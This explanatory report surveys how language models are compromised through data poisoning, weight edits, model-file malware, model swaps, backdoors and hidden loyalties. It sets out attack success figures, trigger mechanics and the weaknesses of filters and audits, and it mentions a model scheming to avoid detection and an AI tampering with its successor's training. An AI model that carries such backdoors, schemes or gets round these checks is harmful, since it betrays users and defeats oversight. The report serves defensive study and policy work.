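# Tools for preventing, detecting and repairing compromised AI models: what exists and what is missing

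## What is a compromised AI model, and how does one come about?

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting it piece by piece. Its behaviour depends on its weights, billions of numbers that training sets automatically. A model is compromised when someone has secretly altered its behaviour, file or training without authorisation. The attacker might want the model to insert security holes into one company's software, or might just want a rival's model to perform badly.

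In the established terms of computer security, such tampering damages a model's integrity. The other two main concerns are confidentiality, which for AI mostly means stopping thieves from copying the weights, and availability, which means keeping the service running. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), argue that integrity has had too little attention. Companies work to prevent outages because outages cost them money, and the research organisation RAND has published a framework for preventing the theft of weights, but they write that nobody has published an equivalent for tampering.

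### How developers make a model, and where tampering can enter

Developers begin with pre-training. They run an enormous amount of text, much of it scraped from public websites and code repositories, through a program that repeatedly adjusts the model's weights until the model predicts text well. The resulting model has broad abilities but is a poor assistant, so developers then improve it with post-training. They train it on a smaller set of worked examples (supervised fine-tuning) and then reward it for good answers (reinforcement learning). Throughout training, they save copies of the weights, called checkpoints.

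The developer then releases the model. Some companies keep the weights on their own servers and sell access, while others publish the weights as a file. Anyone can download such an open-weight model, train it further and publish the new version. A model often runs inside a harness, which is software that supplies it with files and web pages and carries out the commands it issues. The model and harness together are called an agent. A coding agent often has the same permissions on a computer as the person who started it.

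An attacker can interfere at any of these stages, but Banerjee and Aarne worry most about the training data. Data poisoning means placing material in that data so that the model learns something its developer did not intend. *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), describes how outsiders can do this by putting corrupting content online and waiting for a developer to collect it. Outsiders cannot control whether their text survives the developer's filters or has the effect they want, but they may not need much of it. Anthropic and its partners planted simple backdoors in models of up to 13 billion weights with only 250 documents. Poisoning the post-training data usually takes an insider, because most of that data is private. But an insider can study the filters beforehand, and Banerjee and Aarne suspect that companies vet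 this data less strictly than what they scrape from the web.

Someone with access to the finished weights can also edit them directly. Banerjee and Aarne give this a low priority because crude edits are easy to detect. Weights set to zero are easy to spot, and random noise sharply raises the model's error rate, which the developer can see by comparing the model with a saved checkpoint. In an earlier blog post, Banerjee warns that developers in a hurry may skip this comparison. More precise edits are harder to dismiss. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes how an attacker could plant a hidden command in a capable agent by editing fewer than ten neurons, the network's small computing units. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* that the technique needs no retraining. The Microsoft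 researchers also found that frontier AI agents could identify the anomalous edits, so Banerjee and Aarne may still be right to give direct editing a low priority, though for a different reason than the one they gave.

An attacker can also hide ordinary malware in the file that holds the model. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes this from poisoning the model itself. If the file or its metadata contains malware, loading the model runs the attacker's code on the user's machine, though the model's answers may be normal. Conventional malware scanners are the first line of defence against such files, but they can't detect behaviour that the model has learned.

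Finally, in a model swap, an attacker trains a poisoned version of the model elsewhere and substitutes it for the genuine one. Banerjee points out that this bypasses every precaution the developer took with the training data.

### Sabotage and subversion

Banerjee and Aarne divide attacks by purpose. Sabotage degrades a model, for example by making it less intelligent or causing it to waste computing power. Subversion makes the model advance the attacker's interests. They expect performance tests to catch most sabotage. Banerjee concedes, however, that an attack could hurt a model's performance on real work without lowering its test scores, and that a developer who notices a drop may struggle to find its cause.

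Subversion comes in three grades. The mildest is systematic ideological bias, such as a consistent slant towards the Chinese Communist Party. It could do a lot of damage in a model that officials use every day. But it shows up whenever anyone asks about politics, so evaluators can find it with enough questions. Removing the bias is harder than finding it, and so is agreeing on what counts as neutral.

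A basic backdoor, also called a Trojan, is hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger, which can be a word, phrase, topic or situation. A tester who never encounters the trigger sees a normal model. In Anthropic's Sleeper Agents experiment, the trigger was a year and the hidden behaviour was writing insecure code.

Banerjee is unsure how dangerous this makes backdoors. A backdoor that puts security flaws into any American company's code could do enormous harm, but it would be active in so many places that someone would probably notice it before release. A backdoor that depends on one obscure string is far easier to hide, but it affects only code that contains the string. This trade-off gets worse for the defender if the attacker already has a foothold in the target's systems and can put the string there.

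The most serious kind of compromise is a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve one party's interests across many situations, with no fixed trigger. Banerjee and Aarne have in mind a model that schemes for that party and adapts to avoid detection. The attacker's technique might be the same as for a basic backdoor, but the model would be more capable. They judged that the models of the time could not do this but that later ones might soon be able to, so their judgement may soon be out of date. Banerjee's concern rests on two assumptions, that training can reliably instil a chosen disposition and that it is difficult to prove afterwards that the disposition is there. He finds both plausible and would like alignment researchers to be surveyed on them.

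Banerjee and Aarne think states are the most likely attackers. States have the money, the skills and a record of similar operations, though fear of exposure and retaliation restrains them. Insiders are moderately likely, and executives deserve particular scrutiny because they can override security controls and pass off unusual access as a business need. Terrorist groups might try crude poisoning of public data but would be less likely to succeed. An AI system with aims its developer did not intend could also tamper with the training of its successor if it had a part in that work. Banerjee and Aarne leave out criminals seeking money, reasoning that ransomware and theft pay better for less effort.

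### Why reading the code does not help

In an ordinary program, a back door depends on particular lines of code, which a patient reader can in principle find. A language model's code only specifies how to combine the input with the weights, and it can be identical for a clean model and a backdoored one. The two models differ in their weights, where a learned behaviour is usually spread over a great many numbers that mean nothing when read one at a time.

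Two models can behave differently even when the code that runs them is identical, so reading the code would not reveal the difference. HiddenLayer, a security company, used a cryptographic hash to compare files from V3 and R1, two models by the Chinese developer DeepSeek. A hash is a short string that a standard formula computes from a file. Changing a single character of the file gives a completely different string, so two files with the same hash are, for practical purposes, identical. The files that define how V3 and R1 run had matching hashes. Yet the models behave quite differently, because DeepSeek trained R1 to reason at length before it answers.

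Hashes are still useful against model swaps, since an operator can regularly compare the hash of the weights in use with that of the genuine ones. The developer can also sign the hash cryptographically with a secret key, so that anyone with the matching public key can confirm who released the file and that it has not changed since. Neither method shows whether the model was sound when it was signed, so a model poisoned during training can still have a valid signature.

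That leaves examining the model itself, for which evidence is limited. *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), a study of backdoors in coding agents, states that no established procedure exists for certifying that a downloaded checkpoint is free of backdoors.

### How researchers measure attacks and detectors

The methods an examiner can use depend on their access to the model. With black-box access, they can only send the model questions and read its answers, as a customer of a hosted service does. With white-box access, they can also inspect the weights and the activity inside the network while it runs. The developer has white-box access, and so does anyone who downloads an open-weight model.

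Researchers measure the strength of a backdoor by its attack success rate, the share of test inputs containing the trigger that produce the hidden behaviour. Syros and colleagues also use a false-trigger rate, how often the behaviour appears without the trigger. If the false-trigger rate is near zero, ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal the backdoor.

A detector's true positive rate is the share of compromised items that it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of clean items that it flags by mistake. When compromised models are rare, even a low false positive rate can make most alarms false. Suppose a public library holds 10,000 models, ten of them compromised, and a scanner has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%. The scanner would flag about nine compromised models and about 500 clean ones, so fewer than one in fifty alarms would be real.

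### What has happened outside the laboratory

For learned behaviour, as opposed to malware in files, the best-known public cases all leave doubt about what happened or whether anyone intended it.

The most cited case is DeepSeek R1. *Poison in the Pipeline* (Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator, 6 February 2025) gives the first-hand account. Pliny, a pseudonymous researcher, had collected jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules) for more than 25 models in a public repository. Users found that mentioning Pliny's work in a prompt was enough to make R1 drop its restrictions, even without a live internet connection. Figueroa concluded that DeepSeek had trained R1 on the repository. He also recalled a July 2024 discussion in which another participant, Dominick Romano, predicted that planted text would take about six months to surface in new models.

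All of this is inference from the model's answers. The account doesn't examine DeepSeek's training data or cite any confirmation from the company. It also doesn't compare the prompt with a similar one that leaves Pliny out, an easy test of whether the name mattered. R1 might have picked up the idea from the many other people who write about Pliny's jailbreaks, or the prompt might have worked simply as a jailbreak.

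There is even less evidence that Pliny meant to poison R1. Banerjee and Aarne write that Pliny "successfully backdoored" R1 by placing malicious text in repositories. That goes beyond the first-hand account, which never states that Pliny published the collection to poison a model. In his earlier post, Banerjee wrote that he knew of no evidence that Pliny had been secretly poisoning repositories. His example there was xAI's Grok 4, which was trained on X posts full of Pliny's jailbreaks and dropped its safeguards when given a short prompt containing Pliny's name. He called that backdoor inadvertent. R1 probably took in some of Pliny's material, but nobody seems to have shown a deliberate attack.

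The intent is clearer in the case of the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that has published millions of pieces of propaganda. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) calls it almost certain that the network aims to shape what language models say. DFRLab found Pravda content in Common Crawl, a web archive that many developers use for training, along with signs that models had ingested it. It is doubtful whether this changes the models' answers. Banerjee cites a preliminary study in which only 5% of chatbot responses repeated disinformation, and references to Pravda sites appeared almost exclusively on narrow topics with little reliable coverage. The study's researchers thought a lack of better sources was a more likely explanation than manipulated training data.

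More recently, Alibaba came under suspicion. On 26 October 2026 the Canadian company Cohere reported that Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next had tried to upload a short test string to a storage address in Beijing during a security test, just after its written reasoning had ruled out using any tools. Cohere's test environment blocked the connection. Cohere's Nick Frosst warned that Qwen models "may attempt to contact servers in China without prompting" (Constantin, 2026, *Cohere says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing*). According to Bot Mutiny's *Cohere* (2026), a summary of the coverage, the behaviour appeared in fewer than one call in 100,000, and outside researchers thought a training quirk was a more likely cause than espionage. The security company Check Point then replayed the test and found that the destinations varied. The conclusion Wes (2026) gives in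 his title, *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis*, still looks right.

### What only research has shown

In the laboratory there is no such doubt, because the researchers plant the backdoors themselves. On 12 November 2026, Microsoft's security researchers published *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a study of coding agents. It reports that both poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints can lead to remote code execution, meaning that the attacker's commands run on the user's computer.

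*Kerkoporta*, which appeared the same month and shares three authors with the Microsoft study, gives figures for this kind of attack. Syros and colleagues planted backdoors in two small open-weight models and ran them in three coding tools, with attack success rates of up to 96.2%. In one comparison, the larger model carried out the hidden command in 91% of trials in the coding tool it was prepared for, and in 77% and 63% of trials in the other two. The researchers could also confine a backdoor to a single tool. Its success rate in a different tool then fell to zero, so a tester using the wrong tool would miss it. Some of the backdoored models scored higher than the clean original on standard tests, which gives users a reason to prefer them.

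These results give reason to question Banerjee and Aarne's decision to leave out criminals. Their report is about the most advanced models, which are expensive to tamper with. A small open-weight model costs far less to alter, and criminals already pay for control of programmers' computers.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) showed in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* that poisoned pre-training data can also compromise an agent that issues computer commands, although they tested only single exchanges and one type of command.

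A detector that does well on backdoors planted by researchers may do worse on one that a patient attacker made to last. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, a post on the forum LessWrong by researchers who trained a few hundred backdoored models, argues that most research backdoors come from cheap fine-tuning that would probably never get into a production model. The backdoored coding agents in *Kerkoporta* kept their ordinary abilities, which answers only part of this objection.

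## Can poisoned data be kept out of training?

Poisoned data can be kept out only partly. Developers can exclude crude poison and anything from a source they already distrust, but no published filter reliably stops poison that reads like ordinary text. This gap matters more if an attacker needs only a little poison.

### How little poison is enough

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would protect large models because they train on so much text. Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), the source of the 250-document figure. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data. The documents were meant to plant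 a simple behaviour, producing gibberish when the trigger appeared.

The study measured the attack's success by the rise in perplexity, a score for how unpredictable a text is. A rise of 50 meant noticeably garbled output. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 documents were too few for the attack to work. The largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, with no apparent effect on the result. For a model with 13 billion weights, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. A plausible explanation is that larger models learn from fewer examples, which offsets the dilution by clean text.

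Making a model produce gibberish is not much use to most attackers, though. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the backdoor survives post-training. In a related experiment, they planted a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened it.

No published test seems to have trained a model of more than 13 billion weights from scratch. Hu and colleagues tested a harder behaviour in models of up to 4 billion weights: running an attacker's command. With 2,500 poisoned documents (ten times as many, though about the same amount of text), their largest model produced the command on only 1.4% of prompts, even with 32 attempts at each. When they poisoned 0.1% of the training text, the figure was 10.5% with the same trigger and 92.7% with a more effective one.

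The evidence on model size conflicts. Hu and colleagues found that larger models were easier to compromise in every configuration, and they expect the biggest models to be at least as vulnerable. But Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, planted a preference for one company over its rival in models of up to 1.3 billion weights, and post-training removed more of it from larger models. The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, while the two largest kept less than 15%. The figure of 250 is therefore well supported for simple backdoors in fairly small models, but applying it to anything else is a guess.

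### What a filter would have to achieve

Banerjee and Aarne use the 250 documents to work out how good a filter would have to be. They take each document to be 1,150 tokens (the word fragments in which models process text), or 287,500 tokens in all. If a filter catches 99.9% of poisoned documents, an attacker must submit 250,000 of them, or about 287 million tokens, to get 250 past it. That is 0.00029% of the 100-trillion-token corpus they imagine for a model with 5 trillion weights.

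If a filter catches a share *r* of poisoned documents, an attacker who needs *n* of them in the training data must submit *n* / (1 − *r*). At 99%, that is only 25,000 documents. A state could produce even the 250,000 needed at 99.9%, given that the Pravda network has published millions of articles. Document length hardly matters, since Souly and colleagues' average of 1,680 tokens raises the total for 250,000 documents to only 420 million tokens, or 0.00042% of the corpus.

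Real filters also flag some clean text, as Banerjee and Aarne concede, though they assume a filter that never does. With a false positive rate of 1%, the developer would discard a trillion clean tokens. Anyone checking the rejected text by hand would find about one poisoned token for every 3,500 clean ones. A developer could probably tolerate losing 1% of the corpus, since ordinary quality filters discard far more than that. The loss would matter more if it fell on scarce material such as technical documentation.

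The calculation assumes that 250 documents would still be enough for a model almost 400 times larger than any that Souly and colleagues tested, that crawlers collect everything the attacker submits, and that the backdoor survives post-training. These assumptions may make the attack look easier than it is. But the calculation also assumes that every poisoned document is equally likely to be caught, which probably makes the defense look stronger than it is. An attacker who knows how the filter works can write documents that usually pass, and then no longer needs to submit a thousand times as many.

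### Source records and timestamps

The first tool is a record that developers start when the data arrives. Banerjee and Aarne want it to include a stable web address and a timestamp for each document, along with a log of every change the developers make to the document. If protected storage keeps anyone from altering the record, developers can use it to exclude sources they distrust and to find everything that came from a source that later turns out to be bad. The record also helps trace a behaviour back to training examples, but it doesn't show whether a text is poisoned.

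There is some evidence that poisoned data can be kept out of training. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, studied tools that opponents of AI use against web crawlers. One of them, Poison Fountain, is a live service that feeds crawlers text and code with deliberate errors. It generates new material for every request, so a list of known bad passages would never match it, but the researchers found its output in Common Crawl by searching for its address. Across three such sites they found 564 distinct documents, 14 of them from Poison Fountain. They also found one page from another tool, Nepenthes, in the public training dataset FineWeb, with a timestamp that matched the original capture to the second.

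Knowing which addresses to look for is difficult. Zhang and colleagues took theirs from Reddit posts, then checked two more sites that none of the posts had mentioned, both run by the developer of a third tool. A blocklist based on the posts would have missed these two sites, which accounted for 88.5% of all the tool output the researchers found in the archive.

A page's web address is also a weaker guide to whether its text can be trusted when strangers can write on the page, because a comment planted on a respectable site carries that site's address. Graf and colleagues found comment sections on 3.4% of about 182,000 pages from Common Crawl. So far they have only proposed remedies, though sensible ones: filtering comments separately from the main text, giving less weight to pages that accept comments without a login, and comparing copies of a page over time to spot later additions.

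### Checks on outside suppliers

Developers also buy training data from specialist companies or collect it from contractors. Banerjee and Aarne think this data deserves extra scrutiny. Ideally the supplier would provide an auditable record of who had handled it, but Banerjee and Aarne say methods for giving buyers this kind of assurance need more research. Until those methods exist, buyers have to inspect the data.

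*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested whether three anomaly detectors and a language model acting as a judge could find poison in crowdsourced examples. Most of the set-ups caught none. The best scored 0.378 out of 1 on F1, which combines the share of poison caught with the share of alarms that are correct. Even that detector missed most of the poison, because the poisoned examples looked like ordinary, relevant work.

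### Automated filters

Developers already filter web text for quality. Their software extracts the main text of each page, identifies the language, applies rules about features such as length and repetition, and removes near-duplicates. Some pipelines also use a small model to score quality. These filters were designed to remove junk, but they might also catch poisoned data.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether filtering can keep out poisoned data, using 2,000 responses they collected from Poison Fountain in August 2026. They checked 322 by hand and found errors in 68% of them. StarCoder2's public pipeline for filtering code let through 93.6% of the Poison Fountain code and 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub. Filtering reduced the share of faulty code only from 66.5% to 65.2%.

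Poisoned text passed the filters less often, with between 0.1% and 50.8% getting through depending on the pipeline. But the rule that removed most of the poisoned text removed real technical documentation at an even higher rate. FineWeb's pipeline kept 13.0% of the poisoned text and only 0.3% of the real documentation. A learned quality scorer did no better. It rated 42.6% of the poisoned text good enough to keep, compared with 11.2% of genuine English web pages.

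Other poisoned data also passed filters at rates close to those for clean data. When Zhang and colleagues ran three published sets of poisoned data through the filters, the pass rates were within 6.4 percentage points of those for the clean versions. Graf and colleagues found that 5.5% of pages with planted comments survived filtering, compared with 7.2% of pages with natural ones. Both studies used public pipelines, so companies' private filters may do better. Zhang and colleagues didn't train any models on the Poison Fountain output, so it is unclear how much harm it would do.

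The filters fail because they check a document's form, not whether it is correct. Zhang and colleagues recommend verifying facts, checking that the functions a program calls exist, and testing how the program behaves. That would be expensive for trillions of tokens, and language models may not yet be able to do the job. Six models given the same instructions as the human checkers agreed with them only weakly to moderately (0.16 to 0.57, where 1 is perfect agreement), while the humans scored 0.92 among themselves.

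Filters built specifically for poison can do much better against crude attacks. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested one filter that flags unusually frequent words and another that uses a language model to find suspicious examples. Both caught every example of a backdoor that used a conspicuous made-up word. However, their detection rates were at most 6% on some of the poison published with the paper, even when the defender knew exactly what to look for.

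Some of the best recent results come from other kinds of data. *TraceGuard* (2026) filters pairs of images and text, and caught at least 90% of the poison in each of 19 datasets. Three rival filters caught between 7% and 47% on average. It is unclear how much of this carries over to language models, whose training text has no pictures to compare it with.

*SAGE* (2026), also about images, reports that filters that make no assumptions about the data tend to discard a lot of clean material, while many others need a set of verified clean examples for comparison. One filter's accuracy fell from about 0.9 to 0.7 as its clean set shrank from 20% of the training data towards 0.5%. Some image filters work with as few as 100 clean examples, but if a text filter needed 0.5%, that would be 500 billion tokens of a 100-trillion-token corpus, too many for anyone to verify by hand.

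A developer can also have a model rewrite each document before training. In tests by Graf and colleagues, rewriting removed the poison meant to make a model output gibberish but preserved about two-thirds of the planted claims. One would expect claims to survive, since a faithful rewrite keeps a document's meaning.

### Anomaly detection

Anomaly detectors look for examples that stand out. A common signal is loss, which measures how badly a model predicts an example during training. Detectors use it in the hope that poison will be harder to predict than normal data. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) tested this on 10,000 examples, of which 1% taught the model to refuse certain requests. Discarding the half with the highest loss removed no more poison than discarding half at random. The researchers suspect that the poisoned examples didn't stand out because the model had already learned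 how to refuse. Poison Fountain's text is also easier to predict than ordinary text from FineWeb. Zhang and colleagues measured a median perplexity of 31 for Poison Fountain and 42 for FineWeb.

The table gives the detection and false positive rates from the tests that reported both, or from which both follow.

| Source | Filter and data | Poison caught | Clean data wrongly removed |
|---|---|---|---|
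| Zhang and colleagues | Public code pipeline, Poison Fountain code | 6.4% | 5.0% |
| Draganov and colleagues | Word-frequency filter, crude backdoor | 100% | 0.0% (3.6% on a separate clean dataset) |
| Draganov and colleagues | Language model as judge, crude backdoor | 100% | 6.0% (7.8% on a separate clean dataset) |
| *TraceGuard* | Image and text pairs, average of 19 datasets | 98.4% | 5.4% |
| *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* | Removal of the half with the highest loss | 48% | About 50% |

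None of these results on text comes close to 99.9% against poison that looks ordinary. Even if *TraceGuard* worked equally well on text, an attacker would need to submit only about 15,600 documents, and the developer would lose 5.4 trillion good tokens out of 100 trillion.

The same training example can also be harmless in one dataset and harmful in another, so checking each example separately isn't enough to identify the harmful ones. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), researchers tried to make Qwen3-8B answer someone called Michael in German. Fine-tuning on 5,000 poisoned examples alone did not produce this behavior, but fine-tuning on 500 mixed with 100,000 clean ones did. Draganov and colleagues found instead that the attack's success depended on the poisoned share of the dataset, so clean data did dilute the poison. Given these conflicting results, developers can't safely assume that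 adding clean data will weaken an attack, or that it won't.

### Known-bad samples

An insider might sabotage a data filter by replacing it with a worse one, or by interfering with its development so that it misses certain material. Banerjee and Aarne recommend canary testing, in which the developer plants samples that the filter should catch. If the samples get through, someone may have tampered with the filter, or it may have broken.

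A canary test, which plants poisoned samples to check that the filter catches them, takes little effort and is worth doing, although Banerjee and Aarne report no trial of it. Its main limitation is that it covers only kinds of poison the developer already knows about. The filters that Draganov and colleagues used would have passed a canary test based on the crude backdoor, but they missed nearly all of the newer poison. The developer also has to keep the samples secret from anyone who might tamper with the filter, and keep any that slip through out of the training data.

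Banerjee and Aarne would keep the filters secret too, and split the work between teams so that few people understand the whole system. They acknowledge that this slows the work and concentrates knowledge among a few people. Secrecy also conflicts with open research, where projects such as FineWeb publish their filtering tools for anyone, including attackers, to inspect.

### Why synthetic data needs its own records

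Developers increasingly train models on synthetic data, meaning text that other models wrote. A web address and timestamp are little help here, so Banerjee and Aarne want developers to record which model produced each example. If that model was compromised, it could pass the problem on to every model trained on its output. A developer who learns of the compromise later can find the affected examples only if that record exists.

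Reading the examples is not enough, because a model can pick up a trait from another model's output even when the text has nothing to do with the trait. This effect is called subliminal learning. Banerjee and Aarne write that it occurs only when both models derive from the same base model, so they advise particular care when a developer trains a model on its own output.

That now looks too narrow, because Draganov and colleagues found that text from Google's Gemma 3 could pass a hidden preference to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and to Llama and Qwen models. The strength of the effect varied a lot. One Qwen model named Ronald Reagan as its favourite in 96% of test questions after training on the data meant to produce that answer, but the equivalent figure for Catholicism was only 12%. Models trained on clean data never gave either answer. The records should therefore cover every model that contributes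 text, whoever made it.

When a model has rewritten a web page, the developer needs a record of both where the page came from and which model rewrote it. These records will still have gaps, because scraped web pages already contain a lot of unlabelled text written by models.

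## How are training systems protected, and can a training run be checked afterwards?

Filtering training data achieves little if someone can alter the data, the filter or the weights afterwards. Ordinary security controls make such changes hard for outsiders and most employees, but are much less effective against people authorized to approve them. An auditor can check a run afterwards if the developer kept the right records and the auditor can repeat the computation. Researchers have demonstrated this on models of up to about 2 billion weights, far smaller than the leading models.

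### Controls inside the developer

The most basic control limits who can change training data. This stops an intruder with a salesperson's stolen password, but not one with a data engineer's. Banerjee and Aarne therefore want more than one person to approve any change to a dataset or filter, so that one stolen account or disloyal employee isn't enough to make it. They would apply the same rule before a new model goes into service. Someone independent would confirm that its weights match the approved checkpoint, and a log would record who approved the release, what testing was done and what behaviour the developer intended.

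Waiting for approval is probably tolerable for a release every few weeks, but less so for researchers who change their data mixture several times a day. The protection approval gives also depends on what the approver can realistically check. Nobody can read a million new documents, so the second person mostly vouches for where they came from.

Write-once storage lets people add data but not change or delete it, which protects a dataset even from someone who later gains an administrator's password. Banerjee and Aarne also suggest keeping copies in separate places and re-hashing them regularly to detect changes. This takes extra storage and is somewhat awkward, since developers constantly clean and remix their data, and each version needs its own protected copy or a record of the changes. Write-once storage also doesn't remove poison that was already in the data when it was stored.

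Logs need protection too, because an intruder may try to erase the evidence. One method is a hash chain, which *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) applies to a training run. After each step, or at chosen checkpoints, the developer writes an entry with the step number, the documents used, some test scores and a cryptographic commitment to the new weights. The developer then hashes the entry together with the previous hash:

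*h*ₜ = SHA-256(*h*ₜ₋₁ ‖ entryₜ)

If someone alters an old entry in a hash-chained log, every hash after it changes, so the last hash no longer matches a copy kept elsewhere. The hashing takes very little computing time. But a hash chain only reveals changes made after an entry is written, so the chain is still valid if an engineer enters false information in the first place.

Splitting filter work between teams makes the approval rule harder to apply well, because a person who knows only one part of the system can't easily judge a change to the whole. Banerjee and Aarne also recommend stronger insider-threat programmes (vetting staff and watching for unusual access), but don't say what these should contain.

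They write that many of these measures slow people down so much that companies don't adopt them, though they give no figures for the delay. Research on making the controls less annoying may therefore help as much as inventing new ones.

### The October 2026 intrusion at Anthropic

An intrusion at Anthropic offers limited evidence of how one company's controls work in practice. On 26 October 2026, Cathedral, a security startup, disclosed that its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's internal business systems in under 12 hours. Chowdhary (2026) reports in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* that the agents got in through other companies' sales, HR and IT software and reached salary details, meeting transcripts and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models. Anthropic confirmed access to a limited set of systems but said that Cathedral never reached model weights,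 source code or customer conversations.

The two companies disagree about how serious this was. According to *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026), Anthropic said that Cathedral had spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software before turning to a supplier's. Anthropic also said that its monitoring had flagged "some of Cathedral's activity" before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. The word "some" implies that the monitoring missed the rest of the activity.

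If Anthropic's account is right, the separation between its business systems and its models held. Changing a training dataset would also take much more access than reading HR files. But internal messages and staff records could help an attacker choose whom to target next. In the fictional attack that opens Banerjee and Aarne's report, the intruders begin by phishing pre-training engineers and then study the company's data filters.

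Suppliers were also the weak point in April 2026, when outsiders gained access to Anthropic's restricted model Claude Mythos. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes them as a handful of people in a private Discord group. They reportedly used the credentials of a member who worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, along with details from a data breach at the AI training startup Mercor. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Anthropic saw no sign that its own systems were affected. The outsiders used the model without permission, but nothing suggests that they altered it.

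### People with the authority to make changes

Access limits and approvals work best against unauthorized people. An executive who can override them may also influence the internal review meant to catch misuse. Requiring a second person's approval is a weaker safeguard if that person's career depends on the first approver. Banerjee and Aarne cite Theranos, Volkswagen and Enron as evidence of what can happen when power is concentrated without accountability. These scandals show that executives sometimes deceive on a large scale, but none involved tampering with an AI model, so they don't show how likely such tampering is.

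Engineers have less authority than executives but more direct access, because they work on the training code, data and weights every day. Their actions also attract less attention. The law may not deter them much. Banerjee and Aarne think the US Economic Espionage Act clearly applies when a foreign government is involved. Prosecutors would probably bring other cases under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but as far as Banerjee and Aarne know, no court has tested whether that act covers employees who subvert a model using access they legitimately had.

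Against such people, a developer needs evidence that doesn't rest on the word of whoever ran the training.

### What a full record would hold

A trusted hash is enough to check whether a finished file has changed. But during training the weights change at every step, so there is no correct hash to compare them with unless someone repeats the step.

Banerjee and Aarne list what a full record might contain for each training step: the weights before and after, the gradients (the directions in which training adjusts the weights), the optimiser state (running averages that guide those adjustments), the hyperparameters (settings such as the size of each adjustment), the loss, the random seeds and the batch of training data. They expect storing all of this to be a major bottleneck.

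At two bytes per weight, one copy of a hypothetical 5-trillion-weight model takes up about 10 terabytes. If training took a million steps, saving the weights at every step would require about 10 million terabytes, not counting gradients or optimiser state. Saving them every hundredth step would still require about 100,000 terabytes.

Much of that record would be unnecessary if auditors could recompute it. In theory, the starting weights, settings, seeds and ordered data determine everything that follows, but two runs of the same recipe end with slightly different weights even without tampering. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) traces this to how computers round numbers. Rounding can make a sum depend on the order of addition. If a machine keeps three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two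 small numbers first gives 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101.

A graphics processor splits long sums across thousands of parallel lanes, and different chips combine the results in different orders, which can slightly change the total. Different chips also generate different random numbers from the same seed. Many training programs have a "deterministic mode", but it guarantees the same result only on the same machine. An auditor using different hardware must therefore accept small differences, and a small enough backdoor could go unnoticed among them.

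### Proof-of-training-data

Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) explains why auditors can't practically check a training run by repeating all of it. The repeat would cost as much as the original, and the developer would probably refuse to hand over its data and weights. In an earlier scheme, proof-of-learning, the auditor repeated only selected stretches between checkpoints. It was meant to settle who owned a model, so it had to resist only cheats who used less computing power than the original trainer.

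Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, pursued the harder goal of letting a developer convince an auditor that a given dataset, and no other, had produced a model. The developer hands over the data, the code and a series of checkpoints, and the auditor looks for signs that the developer's account is false.

First, the developer hashes the entire dataset, along with a random number it chooses, to produce the seed for the run. The seed fixes the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one bit of one document would give a completely different order, so it is very hard to invent a harmless dataset afterwards that fits the same checkpoints.

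The auditor then tests what the model remembers. Language models briefly become better at predicting text they have just trained on. For a document *d* and a checkpoint *W*, Choi and colleagues measure this as

*M*(*d*, *W*) = average loss on unseen text − loss on *d*

If the developer's account is true, *M* should peak at the first checkpoint after the model trained on *d*. The auditor also looks for unusually large changes in the weights between checkpoints, and retrains any suspicious stretch of training to see whether the result is close enough to the checkpoint the developer reported.

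Choi and colleagues tried this on a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights, trained for 18,000 steps with a checkpoint every 1,000, and on published checkpoints of models with up to 1 billion weights. The memory test detected invented checkpoints using 1% of the data. It couldn't detect secretly added data, because the auditor can't test documents nobody has disclosed. But when the researchers added 5% or 50% extra data to one stretch of training, the weights changed by a suspicious amount and retraining confirmed the discrepancy. The new tests took 1.3% as much computation as the original training, not counting any retraining.

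The method does not solve the backdoor problem, as Choi and colleagues acknowledge. It misses small additions of data and small direct edits to the weights. The 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' experiments came to about 420,000 tokens, which is less than the data in one training step of the GPT-2 run and under 0.1% of the data used between two checkpoints. The smallest addition that Choi and colleagues tested was more than fifty times larger. Their defence against invented datasets also can't cover reinforcement learning, an important part of post-training, because nobody knows the data in advance.

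### Proof-of-Training-Steps

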